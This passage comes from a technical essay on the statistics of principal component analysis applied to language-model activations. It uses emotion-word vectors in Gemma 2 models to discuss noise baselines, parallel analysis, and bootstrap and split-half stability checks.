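PCA on the 171 vectors gave a first component with about 27 percent of the variance and a second with about 14 percent. They matched two dimensions that psychologists have long used to describe emotion: valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, or how activated a person feels. For the 45 words with human ratings from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, PC1 correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81 and PC2 with rated arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues also noted that arousal was a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

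Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. He had Claude write a new set of stories to the same design, and read Gemma's activations at layer 31 of 46. The first three components explained 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. PC1 ran from words such as "optimistic" and "kind" to "terrified" and "hysterical", and correlated with pleasantness at 0.72. PC2 ran from "playful" and "outraged" to "nostalgic" and "serene", and correlated with arousal at 0.67. When he shuffled the ratings among the words 5,000 times, no shuffle matched either correlation.

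PC1 hardly correlated with arousal (−0.13), and PC2 hardly correlated with pleasantness (−0.02). Hollowell takes this as evidence that the axes are valence and arousal rather than a rotated blend of the two. This counts against a blend of PC1 with PC2, but those components were unlikely to mix anyway because there is a wide gap between their eigenvalues. The low correlations don't rule out a blend of arousal with whatever PC3 represents.

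All of these correlations come from a PCA on the full list of 171 words. When Hollowell refitted the components on the 45 rated words alone, arousal rotated off PC2. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had used a list of 27 words and found no single component for arousal in three other models. To find out why, Hollowell also tried random subsets of 27 words. Arousal moved off PC2 in two-thirds of them, and its median correlation with PC2 fell to 0.43. Hollowell counts an axis as replicated only if it is stable across word lists and layers, so he did not count arousal.

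### What the leakage formula predicts for these words

The leakage formula can show whether mixing of this size is surprising. The calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the emotion words as random draws from a Gaussian population and the variance shares in Hollowell's sample as the true ones.

| Leakage | Gap in percentage points | With 171 words | With 45 words | Words needed to reach 0.1 |
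|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 into PC2 | 13.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20 |
| PC1 into PC3 | 15.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 14 |
| PC2 into PC3 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 490 |

Even with 45 words, the valence axis doesn't mix much with neighbouring components. With all 171 words, the estimated PC2 would typically be about 30 degrees from the true PC2. With 45 words, the formula goes above 1, so PC2 and the component it mixes with are undetermined. English might not have the 490 reasonably distinct emotion words needed to determine the arousal axis to this standard.

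The Davis–Kahan bound is even less encouraging. With 171 words, the √(r/n) rule from the previous section gives an error in the covariance matrix of around 4 percentage points, up to a constant factor. The bound on the sine of the angle between the estimated and true PC1 is then about 0.6, which corresponds to 36 degrees. For PC2 the bound is above 4, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1.

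The 1.8-point gap between PC2 and PC3 in Hollowell's data could be due to chance. Chance covariance pushes the eigenvalues of a sample apart, so two directions with equal true variance will look unequal in almost any sample. If PC2 and PC3 each had a true share of 12.5 percent, Gaussian samples of 171 words would show an average gap of about 2.4 points, which is larger than Hollowell's. His shares are therefore compatible with a population in which the two directions have equal variance, although they don't prove it.

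Someone wrote the list of 171 words rather than drawing them at random, and it contains near-synonyms such as "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" that are far from independent. For a claim about only these words, the list is the whole population, and PC2 is well defined apart from the small error from sampling stories. The formula matters for the broader claim that arousal is the second axis of the model's representation of emotion, whatever words a researcher uses.

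The subsets of 27 words were random draws, so they give a fairer test. The formula gives a leakage of 1.8 with so few words, so the axes are again undetermined. In the full fit, the best direction in the plane correlates with arousal at 0.75. If PC2 pointed in a random direction within the plane, its correlation with arousal would therefore have a median of about 0.53, with the middle half of the values between 0.29 and 0.69. Hollowell reports a median of 0.43, with the middle half between 0.19 and 0.65. These correlations are slightly lower than a random orientation in the plane would give, perhaps because some of the higher components also mix into the plane when there are so few words.

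### The same plane in six models

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the analysis to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. He gave all six models the same stories. PC1's correlation with pleasantness stayed between 0.711 and 0.777, but PC2's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.363 to 0.668.

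The variation nearly disappears when PC2 and PC3 are used together. Hollowell calculated the multiple correlation, the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the two scores can reach with the arousal ratings, and found that it was between 0.725 and 0.750 in every model. Adding a component can never lower the multiple correlation, so some improvement is automatic, but with 45 words an irrelevant component would typically raise a correlation of 0.363 only to about 0.39. PC3 therefore contains much of the arousal information that PC2 lacks.

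In the base models, arousal's correlation with PC2 alone rises with model size, from 0.499 to 0.577 to 0.668, while the amount PC3 adds falls from 0.225 to 0.149 to 0.078. If PC2 and PC3 scores are roughly uncorrelated over the rated words, the best direction for arousal is about 46 degrees from PC2 in the smallest base model, 37 degrees in the middle one and 26 degrees in the largest. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, where the correlation with PC2 is 0.363, the angle is about 60 degrees, so the best direction is closer to PC3 than to PC2.

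The multiple correlation suggests that larger and smaller models carry much the same information about arousal but divide it differently between two components. Someone who looked only at PC2 would instead conclude that larger models represent arousal more strongly. Reading the smallest base model just one layer later raises its PC2 correlation from 0.499 to 0.656. Hollowell leaves the question open. He did not preregister the comparison of PC2 with the joint fit, and he treats it as a supplementary check.

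The refits on the 45 rated words matched the earlier results. PC2 and PC3 had almost equal variance, and arousal correlated best with PC3 in all six models, at 0.67 to 0.77. Resampling the words changed the order of the two components.

The agreement between models is consistent with this mixing. Hollowell lined up the planes of PC1 and PC2 from different models, using the full list of words, and never had to rotate one by more than 2.2 degrees. Rotation within that plane could only come from mixing PC1 with PC2, which the wide gap prevents. If PC2 turns towards PC3, it leaves the plane, and no rotation within the plane can remove the resulting mismatch. Most of his comparisons showed more mismatch than resampling the stories would produce. The models also shared a word list, so their agreement isn't evidence of what would happen with different words.

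### Claims about a plane

Hollowell's results support claims about the plane containing PC2 and PC3 much better than claims about the individual axes. Turning the axes within the plane doesn't change the share of variance the two components account for together (25 percent in the largest base model), the distances between words in the plane, or the fact that some direction in it correlates with arousal at about 0.75. The position of the axes does matter for claims that PC2 is arousal, that one word scores higher than another on it, or that adding it to the activations would make a model's writing more agitated.

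The plane itself depends on the gap between PC3 and PC4, and a different list of words can move arousal out of it. For one comparison, Hollowell refitted the components on 126 of the words and used a different set of human ratings. In three of the six models, arousal then correlated best with PC4. A researcher who found this would have to extend the claim to a larger subspace or limit it to the valence axis.

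Making a claim about a plane also gives up part of PCA's advantage of not needing labels. PCA can find the plane, but identifying the arousal direction inside it takes human ratings. With only 45 rated words, that direction has its own sampling error.

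## How many components stand above noise?

With 64 prompts, PCA returns 63 components whether or not the activations contain any structure. To count those that reflect structure, a researcher must compare their variances with those that noise alone would produce, so the count depends on what the researcher assumes about the noise. Most tests assume that noise in different coordinates is unrelated. Activations probably violate this, so the tests tend to count too many components, although a dominant first component can make them count too few.

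### The spectrum of pure noise

In the white-noise example, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and 64 prompts, the true variances are all equal, but the sample variances range from about (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)², where γ = d/n. Here γ = 64, so the range is about 49 to 81, and each component has between 1.2 and 2.0 percent of the total variance. The first ten together have about 19 percent. It takes about 41 components to reach 70 percent and 59 to reach 95 percent.

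These variances slope steadily downwards when plotted from largest to smallest. Noise alone also produces a downward slope, so the slope is not evidence of structure. Researchers often look for an elbow in the plot and keep the components before it, a rule that Dobriban (2017) calls subjective in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*.

### Inflated eigenvalues

Noise also inflates the eigenvalues of real directions. The calculation of the detection threshold already gave the approximate sample variance of a direction whose strength θ is above it:

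s²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

The product of the first two factors is the true variance, and the last factor is the inflation. The table shows the formula's results for the three directions from the earlier example, treating each as the only real direction in its data set.

| Direction | True variance | Sample variance | True share | Sample share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 640) | 641 | 705 | 13.5% | 14.9% |
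| Medium (θ = 64) | 65 | 130 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Weak (θ = 16) | 17 | 85 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Largest noise component | 1 | 81 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The inflation occurs because the 63 components absorb the variance of more than 4,000 directions that have no component of their own. Weeraratne, Hunt and Kurz (2025) list this among PCA's problems with few observations, noting that the first n − 1 eigenvalues are too high and the rest, which are estimated as zero, are too low. They propose estimating the covariance from differences between pairs of observations. There are many more pairs than observations, but every difference lies in the space spanned by the centred observations, so the method in its basic form can't find new directions.

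The inflation adds between 64 and 68 to the variance of each real direction in the table. This hardly matters for the strong direction, but it doubles the medium direction's variance and multiplies the weak direction's by five. If the noise is even, a researcher can undo the inflation by solving the formula for θ.

### Shares of variance need a baseline

Papers often report how many components explain 70 or 95 percent of the variance. This count can never exceed n − 1, so a small sample always looks low-dimensional next to a model with thousands of coordinates. The count means little unless it is compared with the count that noise would give for the same n and d.

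Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, ran PCA on Qwen3-4B's activations for 150 prompts that people had rated for harmfulness. The first 42 components accounted for 64 percent of the variance and the first 119 for 95 percent. With 150 prompts there are at most 149 components, and white noise would need around 137 of them to reach 95 percent, so the figure of 119 mostly reflects the number of prompts. The 64 percent is better evidence of structure, because the first 42 components of white noise would account for only about 35 percent.

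Li and colleagues used the components to predict the harm ratings, which doesn't require each component to be a real direction. Their model with 42 components had an R² of 0.339. When all 119 were available, the model selected 70 and R² rose to 0.391. In an ordinary regression, 70 unrelated predictors would fit about 47 percent of the variance among 150 average ratings by chance, so a gain like this needs checking on prompts left out of the fit.

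With very few items, the first components have a large share of the variance even when the data are noise. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed vectors for six emotions from several sets of stories and images. Six vectors give at most five components, so an even split would give any two of them 40 percent of the variance. The first two had 55 to 75 percent, depending on the model and the source. A share of 75 percent is well above chance, but 55 percent is less convincing because noise spread evenly over only 50 directions would also give the first two components a little over half.

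The noise baseline can also support a claim that vectors vary along few directions. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 components to cover 70 percent of the variance among their role vectors, while white noise would need more than 200. But the components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in the models' responses to 18,777 ordinary chat prompts. The role vectors vary along few directions partly because the researchers built them to differ by role and averaged away most other differences.

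*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations from two or three requests for each of 15 tools, then counts the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance among the averages. They need fewer components than random points in 2,560 dimensions, which would need about 13 of the 14 possible.

But a component can stand far above white noise even if the model has learned nothing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Pythia-160M, a small language model, with untrained copies that have random weights, using 65,705 activation vectors from 88 articles. In the untrained copies, PC1 accounts for about 4 to 5 percent of the variance at most layers. In white noise with the same number of vectors and the model's 768 coordinates, it would account for less than 0.2 percent. The difference is presumably due to the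 text, in which some tokens are much more common than others.

Lee and Vijayan found that 30 components covered 40 to 90 percent of the variance among their token vectors, and took this as a sign that the models work in a low-dimensional subspace. White noise would give under 3 percent with 4,400 independent rows, or about 13 percent if the rows were equivalent to only 380 independent ones, so the vectors clearly have some structure. But about half of the tokens in the prompts are separators, which are the same in every prompt, and much of the variance may only distinguish separators from words. An untrained model given the same prompts would be a more informative baseline than white noise. Lee and Vijayan did use a suitable control for their main claim, that the answers' scores can be predicted from those of the queries and separators. When they shuffled the answers, R² fell from 0.65–0.99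 to 0.02 or less.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces a fixed cut-off with a baseline made for the data set. Dobriban describes the version most researchers now use, which creates the baseline by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the centred data.
2. Shuffle each coordinate separately across prompts, so that prompt 1 might receive its first coordinate from prompt 40 and its second from prompt 7.
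3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling several times.
4. Keep PC1 if its eigenvalue is larger than most or all of the shuffled first eigenvalues. Then compare PC2 with the shuffled second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

The algorithm in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and requires a component to beat all of them. If the real data were no different from the shuffled data, PC1 would do this one time in 20.

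Shuffling keeps the values in each coordinate but destroys the relationships between coordinates, so the null hypothesis is that the coordinates are independent. Dobriban proved that the method keeps components clearly above the noise and rejects those clearly below it, as long as n and d are large, the noise is independent across coordinates, and each real direction is spread over many coordinates. He had no clear account of what happens near the noise level, where the weak direction lies, at 85 against a noise level of 81.

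Football data show how much the number of items matters. Sharma and Basnet (2026), in *Beyond Unidimensionality*, analysed ratings of 9,669 players on 28 attributes, each scaled to variance 1. The first five eigenvalues were 11.37, 5.73, 2.76, 1.83 and 0.77. Their thresholds, which came from random Gaussian data instead of shuffled data, ran from 1.11 down to 1.07, so they kept four components. With this many players, noise raises the largest eigenvalue to only 1.11 times the average variance of an attribute, compared with 81 times the average variance of a coordinate for 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates.

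#### Correlated coordinates

Noise in activations is unlikely to be independent across coordinates. A change in a prompt's length or topic will affect many coordinates together, and shuffling removes that correlation as well. In the earlier example of uneven noise, the variance was 1 in 410 directions and 0.1 in the rest. Suppose each of these directions is spread over many of the model's coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of about 0.19, and the shuffled data look like white noise with a largest eigenvalue of about 15, compared with about 18 before shuffling. Because the method compares each component with the shuffled one of the same rank, roughly the first two dozen components would pass even though the data contain only noise.

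The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activation space changes the eigenvalues of the shuffled data but not those of the real data. If the 410 directions were coordinate axes, shuffling would preserve the variance along each of them and the baseline would be correct.

Templated prompts cause a related problem. If 64 prompts come from four templates, the components that separate the templates will easily pass the shuffling test, because it treats the prompts as 64 independent items. Those components are real features of this prompt set, but they may be unrelated to the concept under study.

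#### A dominant first component

Very strong components can hide weaker ones. Shuffling turns the variance of PC1 into extra noise, which raises the baseline for every later component. By Dobriban's rough calculation, the method misses a component if its singular value is less than about 1/√n + 1/√d of the sum of the singular values of the real components. With n = 64 prompts and d = 4,096 coordinates, this threshold is 14 percent. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so when one component dominates, each of the others needs about 2 percent of the dominant component's variance to be visible.

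Some language models do have components this dominant. In the trained Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance at layers 3 to 7, and PC2 for less than 1 percent. In a study of 64 prompts with a similar PC1, a second component could account for a fifth of the remaining variance and still fail the test. The obvious remedy is to remove PC1 and repeat the test on what is left, or to normalise the activations first. In Pythia, PC1's share falls from 64 percent at the last layer to 6 percent after the final normalisation step.

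The problem is worse if the dominant component sits in one or two coordinates. This can happen when a model has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Shuffling one coordinate doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled PC1 is nearly as large as the real one. PC1 may then fail the test, and the procedure stops before it reaches PC2.

Passing parallel analysis doesn't make a direction accurate either: the medium direction passes comfortably, at 130 against 81, but is still 45 degrees off.

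### Flipping signs when some prompts are noisier

Shuffling also relies on every prompt being equally noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for half of the 64 prompts and 1 for the other half. Shuffling mixes the two groups, and the largest eigenvalue is then about 405. Without shuffling, the 32 noisier prompts produce 32 components with eigenvalues of roughly 480 to 680. All 32 would count as above noise, although the data have no structure apart from the difference in noise.

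David Hong, Yue Sheng and Edgar Dobriban proposed multiplying each entry of the matrix by a random +1 or −1 instead. Each entry keeps its size, so noisy prompts and coordinates stay noisy, but the correlations disappear. In this example, the largest eigenvalue after sign-flipping would be about the same as in the original data, so the components would not stand out. The null hypothesis is that the entries are independent and symmetric around zero, with variances that may differ.

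This makes sign-flipping the safer choice when the centred vectors have very different lengths. It doesn't help with correlated coordinates, because random signs destroy correlated noise just as shuffling does. Strong components can still hide weaker ones, and a component that passes may reflect a template.

### The threshold of Gavish and Donoho

In 2014, Matan Gavish and David Donoho worked out which components to keep to reconstruct the real signal with the smallest squared error, assuming that the data consist of a few real directions plus white noise. For an n-by-n matrix with a known noise level, the best cut-off for singular values is 4/√3 times √n times the standard deviation of the noise. The constant 4/√3 changes with the shape of the matrix. With 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the cut-off corresponds to a sample variance of about 134, or 3.2 percent of the total.

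This threshold is much stricter than the noise limit of 81. The medium direction, at 130, falls just below the threshold. About half of that component is noise, so keeping it would restore part of the signal without improving the reconstruction overall. A component that fails this threshold may therefore still be real.

The rule assumes white noise and is not a significance test. When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value, which works if most components are noise. The estimate has no clear meaning if the variances fall off smoothly, as they may in activations. The cut-off is strict enough to give some protection against mildly uneven noise. In the example with 410 stronger directions, it would be about 25, above the largest noise eigenvalue of 18. A single strong nuisance direction, such as prompt length, would still exceed the cut-off.

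### Cross-validated PCA

Repeated measurements can separate signal from noise without assuming that the noise is uniform or uncorrelated. Carsen Stringer and colleagues used this approach in a 2019 study of mouse visual cortex, showing each mouse the same images twice. They fitted the components to the responses from the first showing, then calculated every image's score on each component for both showings. For each component, the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the variance due to the images. Noise independent between the showings adds nothing to this covariance on average, even if it is strongly correlated across neurons.

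In the spiked model, suppose that each prompt keeps its position along the real direction from one repeat to the next while all the noise changes. The medium direction's sample variance is 130, but its cross-validated variance is about 64, which is its true extra variance. Noise components have cross-validated variances around zero, typically within 1 or 2 of it. The weak direction has a cross-validated variance of about 12, so it would be easy to see, whereas with ordinary PCA we would have to distinguish a sample variance of 85 from one of 81.

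The null hypothesis is that a component's scores are unrelated between repeats. Running the same prompt through a language model twice normally gives the same activations, so the repeats have to be different texts about the same item. For Hollowell's emotion words, a researcher could split each word's 1,200 stories in half and average the activations within each half to get two measurements. If template or typical length differs between items in the same way in both sets of texts, that difference will count as signal.

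Passing the test shows that the component reflects reproducible differences between these particular items. With 600 stories in each average, very little noise remains, so most of the 170 components might pass, including one that only separates "afraid" from "scared". Like any other use of repeats, the test can't show whether a different list of words would produce the same component.

### Estimating the effective dimension

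Some studies summarise the whole spectrum in one number, often the participation ratio:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

It equals D if D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that small samples bias it downwards. If the data matrix has n rows and samples q of a larger set of neurons, then under simplifying assumptions

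1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/true value.

Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's activations, so nearly all of the bias comes from the number of prompts. With 64 prompts, a true value of 10 would give an estimate of about 9, 100 would give 39, and 1,000 would give 60.

The bias comes from comparing items with themselves. The sum of the squared sample eigenvalues is an average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. For 64 vectors of white noise in 4,096 dimensions, the 64 self-comparisons make up more than 98 percent of the sum, and the estimate is about 63 instead of 4,096. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over combinations of different items, in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

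Chun and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the activation vector of each sentence's last token. The uncorrected estimate depended heavily on the number of sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it hid the finer differences between layers. They also offer a version for noisy data, inspired by the method of Stringer and colleagues, that multiplies values from two repeats.

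The correction is sensitive to small errors when the uncorrected estimate is close to n. By the approximate formula, an estimate of 60 from 64 prompts implies a true value of about 960, and an estimate of 61 implies about 1,300. The participation ratio also gives large eigenvalues so much weight that one dominant component can determine it. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, where PC1 has 93 percent of the variance, the ratio is about 1.15, however many directions share the remaining variance. Even an accurate value doesn't identify the directions. If the true dimension is 100, 64 prompts still give only 63 components.

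## What does resampling the prompts reveal, and what does it miss?

Resampling shows how much a component depends on the particular prompts in the sample. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeats the analysis on random draws from the original prompts. It works well for strong components, but when there are far more coordinates than prompts, it can make a real direction look unstable and noise look stable. Comparing two separate halves of the prompts avoids both problems, although each half has less data. With either method, the result depends heavily on what the researcher resamples. For example, a component that stays much the same with new stories may change when the emotion words are replaced.

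### The bootstrap step by step

For n items, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw n items at random from the original n, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Subtract the average of the new sample, which will differ from the original average.
3. Run PCA on the result.
4. Pair each original component with a new one so that the absolute cosines are as large as possible, using each new component only once.
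5. Reverse any new component whose cosine with its partner is negative.
6. Record the cosines. For a subspace, record the principal angles between the original and the new version.
7. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the spread, for instance the median and the lowest 5 percent.

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If PC2 and PC3 rotate within a fixed plane, their cosines will vary widely from one resample to the next, but both principal angles will stay near zero. The angles therefore show whether a researcher can still make a claim about the plane.

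The whole distribution of cosines matters, because averaging the bootstrap components and reporting only the average's cosine with the original can make a very unstable component look almost perfectly stable. Suppose every bootstrap component is 60 degrees from the original, each tilted in a different random direction. Every individual cosine is then 0.5, but in the average of 1,000 components the tilts nearly cancel, so the average's cosine with the original is above 0.99.

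Step 4 pairs components by cosine because their order often changes. Fisher, Caffo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million*, pair them by rank instead, comparing PC2 with PC2. Pairing by rank suits a claim about rank, such as that arousal is the second component, because it counts a swap with PC3 as instability. If the claim is only that some direction exists, a swap doesn't matter, so pairing by cosine is better. They also advise against rotating the new components to fit the original ones before comparing them, a step some researchers take, because the rotation is part of the real uncertainty about the axes.

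Pairing components by cosine overstates their agreement because it picks the best of many candidates. With 64 prompts of pure noise, the closest match to PC1 could easily have a cosine of 0.3 or more, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02. Running the same procedure on simulated noise therefore provides a useful comparison.

### A fast exact method

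Running PCA 1,000 times on vectors with thousands of coordinates can be slow. Fisher and colleagues avoid most of this computation because every resample lies in the space that the original items span. They run PCA once on the full vectors and keep only the table of scores, which has n rows and at most n columns. They then run PCA on resampled rows of this table.

The resulting small matrix expresses the new components in terms of the original ones. The entry in row j and column k is the cosine between original component j and new component k, so the matrix contains everything required for step 4. The singular values of its top-left K × K block are the cosines of the principal angles between the first K components of each fit. With 64 prompts, each resample is a 64 × 64 problem, whatever the model's hidden dimension.

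Fisher and colleagues tested the method on brain scans of 352 people, with almost 3 million measurements per scan. Computing standard errors for the first three components from 1,000 resamples took 47 minutes on a laptop instead of about four days. The first two components were fairly stable and the third less so. Much of the variation in the second and third components across resamples came from the two rotating into each other.

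The same kind of mixing occurred in overnight brain-wave recordings from 392 women, where PC1 hardly moved but PC2 and PC3 rotated among components 2 to 4. In the individual resamples, PC2's peaks were still there but had shifted in time, towards the pattern of PC3. The error bars on PC2's separate coordinates were wide, which might wrongly suggest that the peaks were not real. Error bars on each coordinate of an activation component could mislead in the same way.

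Every bootstrap resample lies within the span of the original prompts. This makes the method fast, but it also means that the bootstrap can rotate components only within that span and can't recover any part of a direction that lies outside it. In the earlier example with 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, about half of the medium direction's squared length lies outside the span, as does about 80 percent of the weak direction's. Fisher and colleagues expect this limit to matter little if the population varies mainly along a handful of directions.

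### What goes wrong when prompts repeat

The bootstrap assumes that a resample differs from the original sample the way the original sample differs from the population. This assumption fails when there are many more coordinates than prompts, because a resample, unlike a real sample, contains repeated prompts.

If the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, their vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each of the 64 prompts adds a variance of about 4,096/64 = 64 along its own direction. A prompt that appears four times in a resample adds 256 along that direction, and about two resamples in three contain at least one prompt four or more times. The largest eigenvalue, which was 81 in the original sample, therefore averages around 250 across resamples, and its component mostly follows the direction of one repeated prompt.

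These spurious components can outrank real ones. The medium direction had a variance of 130 in the original sample and might have about 190 in a resample, so the component produced by a prompt that appears four times will often rank first. A researcher who pairs components by rank would then find a low cosine between the original and resampled PC1, and might wrongly conclude that there is no real direction.

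The repeats also make a standard correction for eigenvalues unreliable. This correction estimates the bias as the average bootstrap value minus the original value, then subtracts that bias from the original value. It works for the strong direction, which has a true variance of 641, a sample variance of 705 and a bootstrap variance of about 770, so the corrected value is about 640. But it would change the variance of the largest noise component from 81 to about −90, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

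El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, found similar failures with far fewer coordinates per item. They simulated 1,000 items with up to 500 coordinates and checked how well the bootstrap estimated the variance of the largest eigenvalue. With Gaussian data and no real component, the estimate was four times too large at 100 coordinates and up to 60 times too large at 500. For a direction three times as strong as the detection threshold, it was still 1.5 times too large at 300 coordinates and 2.2 times too large at 500.

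The confidence intervals were no better. Intervals from the percentiles of the bootstrap values usually missed the true eigenvalue unless it was very large. Intervals from the bootstrap variance contained it only because they were so wide, and they often also contained the value that would indicate no real component. El Karoui and Purdom explain that resampling amounts to giving the items random weights. The reweighted data look like data in which some vectors are much longer than others, and in high dimensions this difference in length strongly affects the eigenvalues.

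Repeated prompts make real directions look less stable, but resampling also makes noise look more stable because every prompt in a resample comes from the original sample. A resample of 64 contains about 41 different prompts, or 64 percent of the original set. If the data are pure noise, the resample's components together therefore still contain about 64 percent of the original PC1's squared length, while the components of 64 fresh prompts would contain only about 1.5 percent. Agreement with the original fit is thus weak evidence that a component is close to a real direction in the model.

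### When the bootstrap works

Both problems mostly disappear for strong components. For the strong direction, the same approximations give a typical cosine of 0.95 between the bootstrap PC1 and the original PC1. The original PC1 happens to have the same cosine with the true direction, so here the bootstrap gives about the right amount of uncertainty.

El Karoui and Purdom prove that the bootstrap is reliable for a few large eigenvalues that are well separated from each other and from the rest. Their proof requires the ratio of coordinates to items to stay bounded, and it covers eigenvalues, not directions. Fisher and colleagues tested directions in simulations based on the brain-wave data, with 100 to 392 people and 900 to 20,000 measurements each, so the ratio went up to 200. Their nominal 95 percent intervals for the components' coordinates had median coverage between 93.2 and 98.1 percent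 in all 54 settings.

These results are compatible because the simulations of Fisher and colleagues had five real components that together explained about half of the variance. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (2021) proposes the effective rank divided by √n as a rough guide to whether the bootstrap will be reliable, and smaller values are better. For 64 prompts, this ratio is 0.9 in the data set with the strong direction, 8 with the medium direction and 30 with the weak one. For Hollowell's 171 emotion words it is about 0.3, so the bootstrap should work for the leading eigenvalue if the words count as independent items.

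### The split-half check

If we split the prompts into two random halves and run PCA on each, no prompt is repeated within a half or shared between them. Each half is a real sample of prompts, though smaller than the full set.

The cosine between the two halves also has a simple relation to the truth. Let c be the cosine between each half's component and the true direction v. Each component then consists of c times v plus a noise part. The two noise parts come from different prompts, so they are almost perpendicular in thousands of dimensions and add next to nothing to the cosine between the components. That leaves

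r = c × c = c².

The absolute cosine r between the components from the two halves therefore estimates the squared cosine between the true direction and a component computed from half the prompts.

The researcher wants the accuracy of the full sample, though. Well above the detection threshold, the alignment formula gives a squared cosine of 1/(1 + γ/θ) for the full sample, where γ = d/n. Halving n doubles γ, so

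r ≈ 1/(1 + 2γ/θ), which gives γ/θ ≈ (1 − r)/(2r).

Putting this into the formula for the full sample gives

cos² ≈ 2r/(1 + r).

Psychologists use the same expression, the Spearman–Brown formula, to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves. The table shows its values for the three directions from the earlier example.

| Direction | Cosine between halves of 32 | Estimated cosine of the full sample with v | Actual cosine from the full formula |
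|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 640) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Medium (θ = 64) | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weak (θ = 16) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The component from all 64 prompts is half signal, even though the components from the two halves have a cosine of only 0.32. A researcher who didn't correct for the smaller number of prompts in each half would badly underestimate how much of the full component is signal.

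The correction fails near the detection threshold, and it is already starting to fail for the weak direction. The threshold is θ = 8 for 64 prompts but about 11.3 for 32, so a direction with θ = 10 would be partly recovered from the full sample, yet the halves would on average show no agreement. The weak direction is only just above the threshold for 32 prompts, so in many splits one half will miss it completely. A cosine near zero between the halves means that the full-sample component is mostly noise, but it doesn't rule out a real direction.

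The correction also works for mild mixing with a neighbouring component, because the error from mixing shrinks with n in the same way as the error from noise. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the correction no longer applies, because the two axes found in each half may point in any direction within their shared plane. The principal angles between the two halves' planes are then more informative.

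The result of a single split depends partly on luck, so it is better to make a hundred random splits and report the range of r. The splits all reuse the same 64 prompts, so they aren't a hundred independent tests. Averaging over them reduces the error from choosing a particular split but not the error from having only these prompts.

### Overlaps between independent samples

*On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) covers the more general case. It gives formulas for the average squared cosine between components of two independent samples from the same population. One version multiplies the two sample components' squared cosines with each true direction, then adds up these products over all true directions. With a single strong direction, one term dominates the sum, and the formula reduces to r² = c⁴, which is r = c² with both sides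 squared.

Another version of their formula needs only the spectrum of the sample eigenvalues, not the true covariance matrix. A researcher can therefore predict how well two samples should agree and compare the prediction with the observed overlap. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) explains that if the two differ by more than chance would produce, the samples probably come from different populations.

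Bun and colleagues tried this on the daily returns of 300 US stocks. They split the years 2004 to 2013 into two periods of 1,200 days and repeatedly drew 600 distinct days from each. For the components with large eigenvalues, the overlaps did not match the theory, and the mismatch was worst for the component representing the whole market. They think this is probably because these components really changed over time.

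If a researcher splits a file of prompts in the middle, and the first half is mostly questions and the second mostly stories, the two halves may give different components because they represent different populations, even if each has plenty of prompts. A random split avoids this. A deliberate split by topic or source has a different purpose, which is to test whether the component is the same in both populations.

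### What to resample

The studies of emotion words show how much the choice of which unit to resample matters. In his six-model study, Hollowell drew 1,200 stories with replacement from each emotion's 1,200, recomputed all the emotion vectors, and repeated this 1,000 times. Across these resamples, the correlation between PC2 and human arousal ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.009 to 0.023, depending on the model.

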